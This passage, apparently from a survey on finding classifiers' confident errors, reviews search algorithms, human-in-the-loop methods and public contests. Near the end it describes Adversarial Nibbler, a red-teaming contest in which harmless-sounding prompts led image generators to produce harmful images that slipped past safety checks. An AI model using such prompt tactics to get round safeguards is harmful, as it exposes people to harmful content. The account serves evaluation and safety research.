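In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) used Bansal and Weld's released code to run tests on three sets of images: cats and dogs, faces, and footwear. They first adjusted each classifier's scores to improve its calibration. Across 1,000 runs of 50 queries each, the coverage search and the least-confident search both achieved high coverage utility. The coverage search mostly chose inputs with fairly low confidence, and its discovery ratio was close to that of random search.

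In *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020) compared how many errors each method found on the cat and dog photographs. The coverage search and the least-confident search performed about equally, and both beat the bandit and random sampling. This also conflicts with Lakkaraju and colleagues' result, in which the bandit beat the least-confident search on these photographs, although the classifiers and the choice of missing animals were different.

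All of these papers propose a competing method, so the researchers had no reason to make the coverage search look good. But Dong and colleagues were not defending the calibration objection, and their result agrees with the others. Together, the experiments give little reason to expect the coverage search to beat a list sorted by confidence, at least with a threshold of 0.65. They show that a simple search can often achieve coverage without aiming for it, not that coverage is a bad goal.

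### Searching for fragile answers

If sorting by confidence finds mainly the errors that the confidence predicts, a search for overconfidence needs another clue. Bennette and colleagues measure how easily the classifier's answer changes. They alter each image slightly until the classifier gives it a different label, then compare the size of the alteration with what is usual for answers of that confidence. An answer that changes unusually easily may rest on a superficial feature, such as a light background, so the search checks such answers first. This ranking requires no true labels.

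After 20 queries on the cat and dog photographs, this search had found four times as many errors as expected, and after 50 it had found more than twice as many. The other methods found about as many as expected. This search found fewer errors in total than the least-confident search because it chose answers the model was more confident about, with confidence levels similar to those in a random search. The first six errors it found were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which fits a classifier that had seen no black cats in training and learned to associate light colors with cats.

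*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to data other than images and compared it with the earlier searches on three more classifiers. Each search had 50 queries for a pool of 250 inputs, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

| Data | Fragile answers first | Maurer and Bennette's method | Bandit, coverage and random search |
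|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, little overconfidence | About 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Speech sounds | About 2 | About 2 after a slow start | About 1 or slightly above |
| Yeast proteins, strong overconfidence | Highest | Above 1 | Above 1 |

On the film sentences, the confidence scores were mostly accurate, and the ratio correctly shows that there was little to find, which a count of errors would not have revealed. The search starts slowly on the speech sounds because the regression learns little until it has an error to learn from. Bennette and colleagues suggest giving it the first errors from the search for fragile answers. The ratio for that search tends to fall or level off as it continues.

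### Whether variety needs a reward

The image experiments also raised doubts about Bansal and Weld's first complaint. Bennette and colleagues measured how widely each search spread its queries and found no real difference between the methods, including random search, so the bandit did not seem to get stuck in one rich group. Their 2021 paper concludes that a reward for diversity "may not be of practical concern".

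This is plausible for short searches, in which the bandit samples the groups fairly evenly. But the measure does not support the broader conclusion, because it is the average distance from each input to the nearest input that the search checked, whether or not the checked input was an error. A search could do well on this measure by checking photographs from every part of the collection, even if it found errors only on white dogs. The distances also came from pixel values, which have the drawbacks described earlier.

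Coverage is weak in a different way because it treats a region as explained too soon. In the example with two blind spots, the first error earns 2.52, mostly for unchecked inputs, even though it might be an isolated mistake. The second and third errors earn 0.09 each, although only they would show that the inputs fail together.

*ProbeLLM*, which searches for failures of language models, defines a utility that avoids this problem. It counts the failures of each kind up to a cap and adds the counts. With a cap of five, 12 failures of one kind and three of another are worth 5 + 3 = 8, while six of each are worth 10. Failures of one kind add to the utility until there are enough to establish a pattern, and further ones add nothing. Calculating the utility requires deciding which failures are of the same kind, but *ProbeLLM* sorts them only after the search. The paper therefore uses the utility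 to guide the design of the search, which does not maximize it directly.

Other recent work measures variety after the search is finished. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a program to write questions that models working with both images and text get wrong. It reports the failure rate separately for each skill the questions test, because a high overall rate could come from a few weak skills. It improved on earlier methods across the range of skills. The paper also reports that its questions needed 3.30 skills each, against 3.15 for the best earlier method, but this measures the complexity of each question, so a search that kept repeating one complex question would also score well.

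### Clusters of expected errors

The calibration objection is correct that a count of errors means little unless we know how many to expect. But even an expected number of errors can be harmful, because calibration is an average, and a model that is well calibrated overall can still have a blind spot.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A calibrated classifier assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But the group may consist of one half in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. A doctor who plans for a 60% risk will treat both halves badly, even though the classifier is calibrated.

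Inputs with the same confidence can have different true probabilities, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the grouping loss. For squared error, it is the variance of those true probabilities. If two equally large subgroups have true probabilities 0.4 above and 0.4 below the average, the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. A perfectly calibrated classifier has zero calibration loss but can still have a large grouping loss.

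Nobody knows the true probability for each input, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the inputs into regions and compare the regions' average outcomes at the same confidence. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because it misses any variation within a region. In the earlier case of 1,000 answers at a confidence of 0.95, with 50 errors, the variance between regions is 0.0475 if all 50 errors are on white dogs and the white dogs form their own region. If the errors are spread evenly over the regions, the variance is zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in existing vision and language networks, especially when the data differed from the training data.

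Their analysis also explains why Maurer and Bennette's complaint is partly right. Combining answers with different confidence makes the grouping loss look larger than it is, because some regions contain less confident answers. A searcher who treats all answers with confidence above 0.65 alike can make the same mistake and report a blind spot where the model had given lower confidence scores.

Maurer and Bennette introduced the discovery ratio to find overconfidence, but it can also detect a blind spot in a calibrated model. If a search checks only the 50 white dogs, the expected number of errors at 0.95 confidence is 2.5, but the search finds 50, for a ratio of 20. Bennette and colleagues prove that if the expected ratio for a large random sample is above 1, the model must be overconfident at some level of confidence. They add that the proof does not cover inputs that a search has selected.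 The ratio for the white dogs is high because the model is overconfident about them, even though it is not overconfident about its answers at 0.95 as a whole.

However, the ratio, like a count, doesn't measure how varied the errors are. It would also be 20 if the 50 errors came from five separate blind spots of ten inputs each. A user who wants to understand a model's limits needs both the ratio, to see whether the errors are surprising, and a measure of coverage, to see how many different problems they represent.

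One way to get both is to compute the ratio for each group of similar inputs, using a random sample from the group. If the sample is small, though, the ratio can be high by chance. Ten answers given with 0.95 confidence should contain half an error on average, and a calibrated model has a 40% chance of making at least one, which would give a ratio of 2 or more. Three or more errors in ten would be stronger evidence, since a calibrated model has about a 1% chance of making that many. But a searcher who checks 100 groups should expect about one of them to reach three errors by luck, and should draw a fresh sample from any group that does before calling it a blind spot.

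Such differences between groups also occur in language models. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the models it tested tended to be overconfident. In one case, answers with a confidence score of about 0.5 were right only 20% of the time. The degree of overconfidence varied between subgroups that the paper defined by popularity, and between subgroups that a decision tree identified by their similar errors in confidence. A single correction for the whole model would leave some of these groups overconfident.

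## Combining human invention with automatic selection

A bandit algorithm can only search stored inputs. The players in the 2011 game could search the whole web, but they kept returning to the same weaknesses in the model. Later methods divide the work between people and an algorithm. They differ mainly in the person's task, which may be to label an input, alter it, describe why the model fails or steer a search through a very large collection.

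### Labeling

Labeling requires the least of people. In the bandit and coverage searches, the algorithm picks an input and the oracle supplies the right answer. Dong and colleagues' algorithm likewise picks out regions of an image collection where confident errors are likely, and people check the candidates. Every error such a search finds comes from a real input, and labeling works at least as well for photographs as for text, since a glance is often enough to label one.

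However, a label leaves out most of what the person has noticed. Someone who labels a white dog "dog" may see at once that its color misled the model, but the algorithm receives only the word "dog". It has to work out the pattern from further queries, using features that may not capture it.

### Altering an input to contradict a rule

In Contradict the Machine, Vandenhof and Law let workers change an input as well as label it. As in the bandit search, the model is a black box and the goal is to find its confident errors in the critical class.

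The method first looks for short rules that approximate when the classifier gives the critical label confidently. Each rule lists words that must be present or absent. Vandenhof and Law give this example for film reviews, with "positive" as the critical class:

best = 1 AND bad = 0 → positive

An adapted version of CART, a standard algorithm for building decision trees, derives rules from the classifier's outputs. For example, one rule covers every review that contains "best" and doesn't contain "bad". A limit on the number of conditions keeps the rules readable, and no input fits more than one rule.

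The algorithm then chooses a rule and shows a worker a random stored review that fits it and that the classifier has confidently called positive. The worker does one of three things:

- identify: if the review is really negative, the worker reports it as an error
- modify: if the review is positive, the worker rewrites it so that it becomes negative but still fits the rule
- reject: if the worker can't think of a suitable rewrite, they say so

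Suppose the classifier adds up a weight for each word: 1.8 for "best", 0.2 for "comedy", −2.5 for "dull" and 0 for the other words in this example. "The best comedy of the year" scores 2.0, which a logistic regression turns into a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 that the review is positive. The classifier is correct, so the worker has to rewrite the review. Replacing "best" with "worst" would make it negative but break the rule. "The best thing about this comedy is that it ends" is negative, fits the rule and also scores 2.0. The classifier therefore calls it positive with the same confidence, and the worker has created an unknown unknown.

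A rewrite that fits the rule can still fail to produce an error. "Not the best comedy of the year, and a dull one" contains "best" and not "bad", but "dull" lowers the score to −0.5, so the classifier correctly labels the review negative.

### What a rewrite is worth

Each unknown unknown is worth 1, whether the worker identified or created it, and each of the three actions has a fixed cost. Suppose that identifying and rejecting cost 0.1 each and rewriting costs 0.3. Of 20 reviews, workers identify two as unknown unknowns, reject two, and rewrite 16, and 12 of the rewrites become unknown unknowns. The total utility is 14 minus costs of 5.2, or 8.8. If workers only labeled the same 20 reviews, at 0.1 each, they would find two unknown unknowns at a cost of 2, for a utility of zero.

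In this example, rewriting is the better choice as long as it costs less than 0.85, which is more than eight times the cost of labeling. Rewriting could exceed that limit, because reading a short review may take a few seconds while inventing a contradiction may take a minute.

The algorithm chooses a rule by Thompson sampling, a bandit method that explores through random draws instead of adding a bonus to uncertain options. For each rule, it records how often workers reject the task and estimates two chances: that a stored input is already an error, and that the classifier will get a rewritten one wrong. Each estimate is a Beta distribution, which shows how plausible each possible success rate is given the results so far. The algorithm draws a random value from each distribution, uses these values to compute each rule's expected utility, and picks the rule with the highest utility.

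Suppose three of four rewrites under rule A have succeeded, and nobody has tried rule B. If every success rate was equally plausible at the start, the mean estimate is now 4/6 for A and 1/2 for B. A random draw from B's distribution will exceed one from A's a third of the time, so B has that chance of getting the next query if the rules are otherwise alike.

### Results and ablations

Vandenhof and Law tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk with three text datasets. According to *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021), Vandenhof required workers to have 1,000 approved tasks. Vandenhof and Law grouped the training texts by similarity and discarded texts from one group so that the logistic regression classifier would have blind spots.

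They compared the method with the Bandit for Unknown Unknowns and with a version that gave workers no rule to satisfy.

| Data | Gain in utility over the bandit | Did the rules help? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 film reviews | 67.5% | No clear benefit |
| 500,000 reviews of food sold on Amazon | 32.1% | Yes, greatly |
| 5,000 text messages, spam or genuine | 68.5% | Yes, greatly |

The gains are measured as errors minus costs, so they depend on the costs assigned to the three actions, which the short conference paper doesn't give. They also come partly from errors in new texts that workers wrote, whereas the bandit could only draw on stored texts. Stored and rewritten texts each accounted for a substantial part of the total errors.

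Another version chose rules at random instead of by Thompson sampling, and its utility was not much different, probably because an experienced worker can contradict almost any rule. If all the rules yield similar utility, a bandit has little to learn. Having rules matters more than how they are chosen, because they prevent the easy rewrite. Without a rule, a worker can change "best" to "worst", which changes the true label but also gives the classifier enough evidence to predict the new label correctly.

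The exception was the film reviews, where the rules had a precision of only 60.7%. If precision here means the share of texts fitting a rule that the classifier confidently calls positive, about four in ten texts that fit a rule would not count as errors even if they were negative. A worker who satisfies such a rule may be relying on a pattern that the classifier doesn't follow.

### Whether anyone would write the altered text

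A rewritten review is probably closer to ordinary writing than a text invented from nothing, because it starts from a real review. But the method gives an error on a rewritten review the same value as an error on a review from the test collection, even though the rewritten review exists only because a worker was asked for it. Someone might well write "The best thing about this comedy is that it ends", but the experiment doesn't measure how often real reviewers write that way.

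This matters less for spam if the search targets spam that the filter passes as genuine. A worker who turns a genuine message into spam while keeping its harmless words is doing what a spammer would do, and a spammer who learns of the weakness can send many messages of a kind that used to be rare.

The rewrites may also expose a weakness other than the gap the experimenters deliberately left in the training data. The classifier ignored word order, so it could not reliably detect sarcasm or negation however good its training data were. Workers could probably have written texts it misclassified even without the gap. Such rewrites would be less likely to cause errors in a language model that takes word order into account, so the gains may not carry over to it.

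*Challenge AI Mind* (2018) instead helps workers by filling the text box with a sentence that the model has already got wrong, which they can edit. After each submission, it uses LIME, a technique for explaining single predictions, to show how much each word contributed. A worker who sees that "very good" drove the prediction can keep the phrase and change the meaning around it. This explanation is more specific than a rule, but starting from a known error may encourage workers to submit near-copies of it, as happened in the 2011 game.

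All of these methods rely on text being easy to edit. In 2019, a worker would have needed image-editing skills to change a black dog in a photograph to a white one. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, consider it unrealistic to ask crowd workers to create images that make a model fail. They instead ask workers to describe existing images, and they retrain the model as errors come in.

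### Describing a pattern and finding more of it

Describing a pattern of errors can lead the search to many more of them, whereas a rewrite adds only one. Liu, Guerra and colleagues (2020) extended the 2011 game to use such patterns in *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection*. In their method, Patterned Beat the Machine, people identify patterns among the unknown unknowns already found. Labeled examples of a pattern are then used to train a second model, called an expansion classifier, which searches an unlabeled collection for more inputs of the same kind.

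Suppose people notice that a film-review classifier fails on reviews that praise the actors but condemn the film. In a collection of 100,000 reviews, 500 fit this pattern. If the expansion classifier recognizes 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it returns 400 reviews that fit and 1,990 that do not. The pattern then appears in 17% of the returned reviews, 33 times the rate in the whole collection. Someone still has to check whether the original classifier got each returned review wrong.

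With this division of work, people no longer need to be paid, as they were in the original game, to find more examples of a known failure, because the expansion classifier can collect them. The number of confirmed matches also gives a rough idea of how common the pattern is, which Ipeirotis had hoped to learn from search queries. The additional errors come from an existing collection, so they are as realistic as the collection is.

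The difficulty is training the expansion classifier, which needs enough examples to learn the pattern and can have blind spots of its own. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) points out that the method needs a classifier for each concept, which Liu and colleagues themselves found was often hard to build. Han and colleagues expect the approach to work less well on complex images, because people find it harder to define patterns in them.

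### Failure reports

Cabrera and colleagues leave more of the work to people. They collect failure reports, sentences in which users say how or why they think a model failed. A report might say that a face-recognition system missed someone who was outdoors. They asked for full sentences because short tags were too crude to describe actions and complicated scenes.

A single report is weak evidence because the user sees only the input and the wrong answer and has to guess the cause. The Deblinder system therefore arranges hundreds or thousands of reports on a map, with similar ones close together. A developer who notices a pattern can test it by finding similar images or by altering an image to see whether the model's answer changes.

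The researchers tested Deblinder on a network that detected eyeglasses in portraits with more than 99% accuracy. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the failure reports, and ten AI practitioners used Deblinder to look for patterns in them. They found consistent failures with supporting evidence, and extra training data from the groups they identified improved the model.

Reports from actual users have an advantage over invented inputs, stored inputs and reports from paid workers like those in the experiment, because they describe failures that have happened in use. But users can spot these failures only if they understand the input and see the model's answer. A traveler can tell that a passport kiosk has wrongly detected glasses, but a loan applicant usually can't tell that a credit model has misread their records. Users may also report the failures that annoy them most, so the number of reports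 need not match the number of errors.

Descriptions can also come from language models. Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the questions that a model had got wrong and asked it to describe what they had in common. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) uses either a language model or crowd workers to extrapolate from known errors to new ones.

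### What a model should know and what it does know

*What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) presents Scalpel-HS, a system that asks people to describe what the model should have used to recognize each image and what it did use. In one example, a model confidently classified a kitchen as a conference room. It used a chair and the ceiling, while a person would look at the microwave, oven, counter and sink. The chair explains why the model chose "conference room", but explaining why it didn't choose "kitchen" requires knowing that it didn't use the oven.

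The system first selects a limited number of images for people to study. It describes each image by its objects, the relations between them and their appearance, then chooses the representative images that minimize the total distance from every image to its nearest representative. Each representative and the images nearest to it form a group.

Two separate groups of workers then do one task each. In the "should know" task, workers see a list of objects and relations that a program has detected in the image. They correct the list, rate each item's relevance to the scene from 1 to 20, add what is missing and mark the smallest set of items that would identify the scene. The corrections matter because the program's published accuracy was 33% for objects and 59% for relations. In the "really knows" task, workers see a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the model. They draw boxes around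 the highlighted objects, name them and rate their relevance.

Comparing the two descriptions gives a short explanation, such as "kitchen, missing oven, conference room" or "conference room, extra sofa, living room". The system then flags the other images in the same group as unknown unknowns if the model's confidence in them is above the threshold.

### Testing Scalpel-HS

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues used photographs of nine kinds of indoor scene from the Places and MIT67 collections. They planted nine biases by changing which objects appeared in the training photographs. For example, they left people in the kindergarten scenes but removed them from the other classes, so that the model would associate people with kindergartens. They removed ovens from the kitchens so that the model would not learn that ovens indicate a kitchen.

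Workers described 300 images from each collection. The table shows results for ResNet, one of the two networks tested. Precision is the share of selected images that were errors, and recall is the share of all errors that the method selected.

| Collection and kind of error | Bandit: precision / recall | Scalpel-HS: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Places, misleading object | 63% / 38% | 86% / 52% |
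| Places, overlooked object | 55% / 63% | 71% / 53% |
| MIT67, misleading object | 76% / 38% | 92% / 47% |
| MIT67, overlooked object | 48% / 38% | 65% / 44% |

Scalpel-HS had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the bandit in all eight comparisons, by 3% to 64% and by 31% on average. But the bandit found more of the overlooked-object errors in Places, so Sharifi Noorian and colleagues aren't quite right when they report that Scalpel-HS was best in every setting and on every measure.

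The bandit in turn clearly beat a search of the least confident images on F1, which it did not do in Dong and colleagues' cat and dog experiments. Results for that simple search therefore conflict on other images too, and the kind of error may be one reason. On the overlooked-object errors in Places, the least-confident search had slightly higher precision than the bandit, but on the misleading-object errors it did no better than random selection.

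Results also varied between the planted biases. With ResNet on Places, the system found all 98 errors caused by missing sofas, with no false alarms, but only one of the nine caused by an association between chairs and conference rooms. It also found some errors that nobody had planted, such as hospital rooms that the model classified as bathrooms because of a sink and a counter.

### What the descriptions add

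The comparison with the bandit doesn't account for how much longer it takes to describe an image than to label one. Each task had 300 workers, who earned $1.15 each at an average of $10.25 an hour, so a session lasted about seven minutes and the 600 sessions took roughly 65 hours. If a person can choose among nine kinds of room in ten seconds, the same labor would produce over 23,000 labels. At that rate, labeling all of the roughly 13,000 images in the two test collections would have taken less time and found every error. (The paper lists 1,000 test images for Places, but it also says the 300 described images are 3% of the set, which implies 10,000.)

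The descriptions make more sense for a collection of millions of images, which nobody could label in full, or for someone who wants to know why the model makes errors. Much of the detection performance came from the automatic grouping. With 300 images described, the full system improved precision by 26% and recall by 10% over a version with no human task. Adding the "should know" task to a version that already had the heat-map task improved precision and recall by only 5% each, although it was especially useful for precision when few images had been described.

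The errors occur on real photographs, so realism is less of a concern than with rewritten text. But the planted biases are simple and involve named objects, so a list of objects can describe them. Errors caused by lighting or camera angle would be harder to explain this way. The design is also specific to images, though its central comparison could apply to text if workers marked the words that should decide the label.

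### Steering a search

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdaVision, which gives the user control of the whole search. The user proposes a topic in words, such as "stop sign", and the system uses CLIP, the network that also supplied embeddings for Domino, to retrieve matching photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images from the web. It then runs the model under test on these photographs, and the user marks a few of the results as passed, failed or off-topic. The off-topic label also covers images that are unrealistic for the intended use.

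The next retrieval uses both the topic's name and up to three of the marked images, preferably failures. The system blends the images' embeddings into one vector *q*ᵢ and combines it with the embedding of the topic's name, *q*ₜ:

*q* = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] *q*ᵢ + [sin(λα) / sin α] *q*ₜ

Here α is the angle between the two vectors, and the system draws λ at random between 0 and 1. The search moves from the failed images toward the words as λ goes from 0 to 1. If the failures for "stop sign" mostly show snow, the next photographs will tend to show snow too, and the user can rename the topic "stop sign covered in snow".

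A small classifier, retrained after every round, puts likely failures at the top of the list. When a topic seems exhausted, GPT-3 generates new ones, partly by completing prompts such as "List some unusual varieties of" followed by the object's name. The user ignores any that aren't useful.

### The user study

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken a graduate-level course in machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing. Sixteen tested an image classifier, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector and eight tested a captioning model. Each person did one round with AdaVision and one with a plain version that retrieved images only by the topic's name and offered no suggestions or automatic labels. Rounds lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and the order was random.

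People found close to twice as many failures with AdaVision as with the plain version. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations for classification, 0.88 for detection and 0.97 for captioning, and all three were statistically significant. Twelve of the 40 people found at least two failing topics with AdaVision, compared with one using the plain version. Participants also found the search easier with AdaVision, rating its difficulty 3.05 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.10 for the plain version. The failures included stop signs partly hidden by snow, and kitchen counters where the classifier predicted a microwave that wasn't there.

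Automatic selection made a large difference in AdaVision, whereas the bandit in Contradict the Machine made little. This may be because a worker who can rewrite a review can create an error in it, so it hardly matters which review comes up. AdaVision's users could only find errors that already existed. The classifier failed on just 1.3% of photographs retrieved with a generic description such as "a photo of a banana", so finding ten failures that way takes about 750 photographs.

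In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision's topics with the groups from Domino, the automatic method described earlier. For each of six objects, they took five topics from each method, retrieved new photographs that matched each description and measured how often the classifier failed on them.

| Source of the descriptions | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
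|---|---|---|
| Generic ("a photo of" the object) | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The AdaVision topics came from tests of ViT-H/14, the stronger network, but they also exposed failures in ResNet-50. The table leaves out Domino's unusable descriptions, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". These made up 62% of the descriptions from templates and 33% of those from the captioning model.

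Domino had far fewer photographs to search, however. It grouped photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, which has 50 photographs per category. ViT-H/14's error rate of about 11% leaves around six errors per category, hardly enough for five meaningful groups. AdaVision's users could search five billion photographs. They could also drop a topic when new photographs showed that it was not a real weakness, and the comparison used the topics with the most failures. The result therefore reflects the larger collection and repeated checking as well as human judgment.

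### Repairs and realism

Gao and colleagues then trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 photographs from the topics. Its accuracy on new photographs from the same topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Training instead on 600 generic photographs of the same objects raised accuracy on the topics to 82.5%, so more than half of the improvement did not require finding the failures first. Accuracy did not fall on topics chosen to reveal side effects, such as kitchens that actually contained a microwave.

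AdaVision's photographs come from the web, and users can discard unrealistic ones, so the failures it finds are probably more realistic than invented inputs. But the web collection can't show how much a failure matters in the place where a model is used. Snow on a stop sign, for example, matters much more to a car in Norway than to one in Arizona. Gao and colleagues also warn that LAION-5B and CLIP may work poorly for specialized material such as medical scans or satellite images, and that retrieval gets worse as descriptions become more complicated.

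The method also counts every failure, whatever the model's confidence. To find unknown unknowns, a user would have to add a confidence threshold and discard the failures below it. The basic approach already works for text, since Gao and colleagues borrowed it from earlier tools in which a language model helps the user write test cases. Realism is a problem for text too, because a language model can write a sentence that no user would ever send.

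## Public contests for difficult examples

A public contest opens this kind of search to anyone, whereas Gao and colleagues recruited the people who tested models with AdaVision. Google ran a contest called CATS4ML (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) from 2020 to April 30, 2021. Participants searched a public collection of images for ones they thought image classifiers would mislabel.

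Aroyo and Paritosh, who announced the contest, wanted unaltered images that people could label reliably but many models would confidently get wrong. Researchers could already fool a classifier by adding carefully computed noise to a photograph. Such images show what an attacker could do, whereas Aroyo and Paritosh were interested in failures during everyday use. Like the players of Beat the Machine ten years earlier, participants competed to find a model's errors, but they had to choose images from a fixed collection.

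### How CATS4ML worked

The collection, Open Images, contains about nine million images with labels from a list of some 20,000. A machine assigned the labels, and people had checked only a small portion. The organizers selected 1.3 million images and 24 target labels, although the later results cover only 23. They wanted uncontroversial labels that varied in ambiguity, so the list runs from "muffin" and "canoe" to "nurse", "funeral" and "smile".

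The slides for participants, *CATS4ML*, by Aroyo, Paritosh and colleagues, use muffins as an example to explain the task. A participant searches the collection for images labeled "muffin" and lists any that don't contain a muffin in a file, along with the label. They then upload the file and wait for the leaderboard to update. Feedback was therefore slow, as in the first version of the 2011 game.

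Human raters then judged whether the label applied to the image. An image-label pair earned points if the raters' verdict contradicted the average score of several models. One image could earn points twice with different labels. If the models misclassified a bagel as a doughnut, a participant could submit the image once as a false "doughnut" and again as a missed "bagel".

The published rule rewards any disagreement between raters and models, although the aim was to find confident errors. An image for which the models' average was barely on the wrong side of 0.5 would score as well as one for which it was 0.99.

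### What the participants found

Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* The contest was open to researchers and developers worldwide, but only ten people took part. They submitted more than 14,000 pairs, of which 10,668 were valid and unique. Participants chose their own labels, so the set reflects their choices at least as much as it reflects where the models fail. A quarter of the pairs are for "bird" and only 45 are for "nurse".

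Parrish and colleagues had 19 raters in the United States, India and Canada check each pair. Raters could answer that the label applied, that it didn't, or that they were unsure. If a model's answer differed from the majority's, or the raters disagreed with each other, 14 other raters saw a machine's answer and judged whether it was right. A pair counted as clear if at least 66% of the answers agreed. The researchers also ran six unreleased image classifiers, built between 2015 and 2022, on the submissions.

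| Result | Pairs | Share of unique submissions |
|---|---|---|
| People gave no clear answer | 4,104 | 38.5% |
| Clear answer, all six models right | 1,784 | 16.7% |
| Clear answer, one to five models wrong | 4,070 | 38.2% |
| Clear answer, all six models wrong | 710 | 6.7% |

Fewer than half of the submissions produced a clear error in any of the models. The 710 pairs that all six models got wrong come closest to what the organizers wanted. But the six models are variants of one design, so their shared errors are weaker evidence than errors from six independent models would be. The study also counts how many models were wrong, not how confident they were, so some of the 710 may be known unknowns.

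Raters in the second round also chose reasons for the models' errors. For 55% of the 710 pairs, at least a quarter of the raters chose visual resemblance, such as a bat that looks like a bird. An unusual depiction of the object was a reason for 33% and a misleading background for 30%, with some pairs having several reasons. The paper calls resemblance the most frequent reason for errors, but its totals show that unusual depictions were more common among all the pairs that at least one model got wrong. Resemblance was a reason for only 4% of the pairs that just one model got wrong, so it seems to be typical of the errors that models share.

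### Ambiguous images and labels

The most important result is that 4,104 pairs had no clear answer. Participants had presumably submitted them as model errors, but people could not agree on the right label. This happened much more often for some labels than for others.

| Label | Applies | Does not apply | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 19 | 428 | 92 |
| Chopsticks | 108 | 702 | 67 |
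| Athlete | 630 | 14 | 123 |
| Bird | 1,305 | 43 | 1,433 |
| Thanksgiving | 9 | 7 | 78 |
| Coach | 9 | 19 | 187 |

Some images lack the information a rater needs. A photograph of a turkey dinner seldom shows whether the occasion is Thanksgiving, and a white coat doesn't prove that its wearer is a physician. Even for "bird", which looks much simpler, more than half of the pairs had no clear answer. Raters disagreed or were unsure about paintings of birds, a sports team's bird mascot and a whole roast chicken.

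The raters' backgrounds also affected their answers. For one drawing of a bird, two-thirds of the American raters accepted the label, three of the five Canadians rejected it, and all the Indian raters were unsure.

After allowing for differences between individual raters, the wording of the question alone explained about 8% of the variation in answers, compared with 6% for the label and 1% for the rater's country. For one image, 68% of raters said yes when asked directly whether it showed lipstick, but 71% of other raters, who saw that a machine had said no, agreed with the machine. Of the 8,326 pairs that went through both rounds, 36% changed category. All but 15 of these changes were to or from "no clear answer" rather than between a clear yes and a clear no.

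These results are a problem for any search that relies on an oracle, because the oracle's answer may depend on who is asked and how. A small panel also makes this disagreement hard to detect. The data originally released from the contest had five ratings per pair. If opinion on an image is evenly divided, five yes-or-no votes still produce a majority. Half the time that majority will contradict the models, so an ambiguous image can be mistaken for a model error.

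The ambiguous images are still useful for detecting overconfidence. If a model reports 0.99 for "bird" and half the raters disagree, it is overconfident whichever answer is correct. Detecting this requires keeping the raters' votes instead of reducing them to one label. Aroyo and Paritosh had complained that test sets leave out real-world ambiguity. Parrish and colleagues recommend measuring ambiguity in every dataset and choosing raters from the communities that a model will affect.

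### Contests against a live model

Aroyo and Paritosh described CATS4ML as a complement to DynaBench, a platform from Facebook's AI research group on which people write new examples and see immediately whether a model fails on them. Contests of this kind can discard any example the model gets right.

Adversarial Nibbler, which Aroyo and Parrish also helped to run, applied the idea to models that generate images. Anyone could enter, and the organizers sought participants from varied backgrounds, hoping to find harms that a company's own testers would overlook. Participants tried to write harmless-looking prompts that produced harmful images. For example, a request for a horse asleep in a pool of red paint contains no violent words, but the image may look like a slaughtered animal. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first round produced more than 10,000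 pairs of prompts and images, and that people examined about 1,500 of them in detail. Automatic safety checks had passed 14% of the images that people considered harmful.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known contest in which a model screens the entries is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected the questions in the fall of 2024. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that they wanted a harder test because language models were scoring above 90% on popular ones.

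According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Each question needed a short answer that a program could check. The organizers first tested each question on several leading language models. Exact-answer questions advanced only if the models failed them, and multiple-choice questions only if the models did no better than chance. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed this test.

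Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then scored the questions and sent comments to the contributors. In a second round, organizers and expert reviewers chose the final set. They published 2,700 questions and kept others private to check later whether models had memorized the public ones.

The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, totaling $500,000. Contributors of accepted questions could also become co-authors of the paper. The top prize was 10,000 times the full bonus in the 2011 game. The prize also depended on reviewers' opinion of the question, so contributors probably had less to gain from repeating the same trick.

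After publication, the organizers paid people to report mistakes until March 21, 2025. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. The final version, released in April 2025, has 2,500 questions.

The early 2025 figure in the table comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test. Scores have risen quickly since then.

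| Test | Date | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | Early 2025 | 8% |
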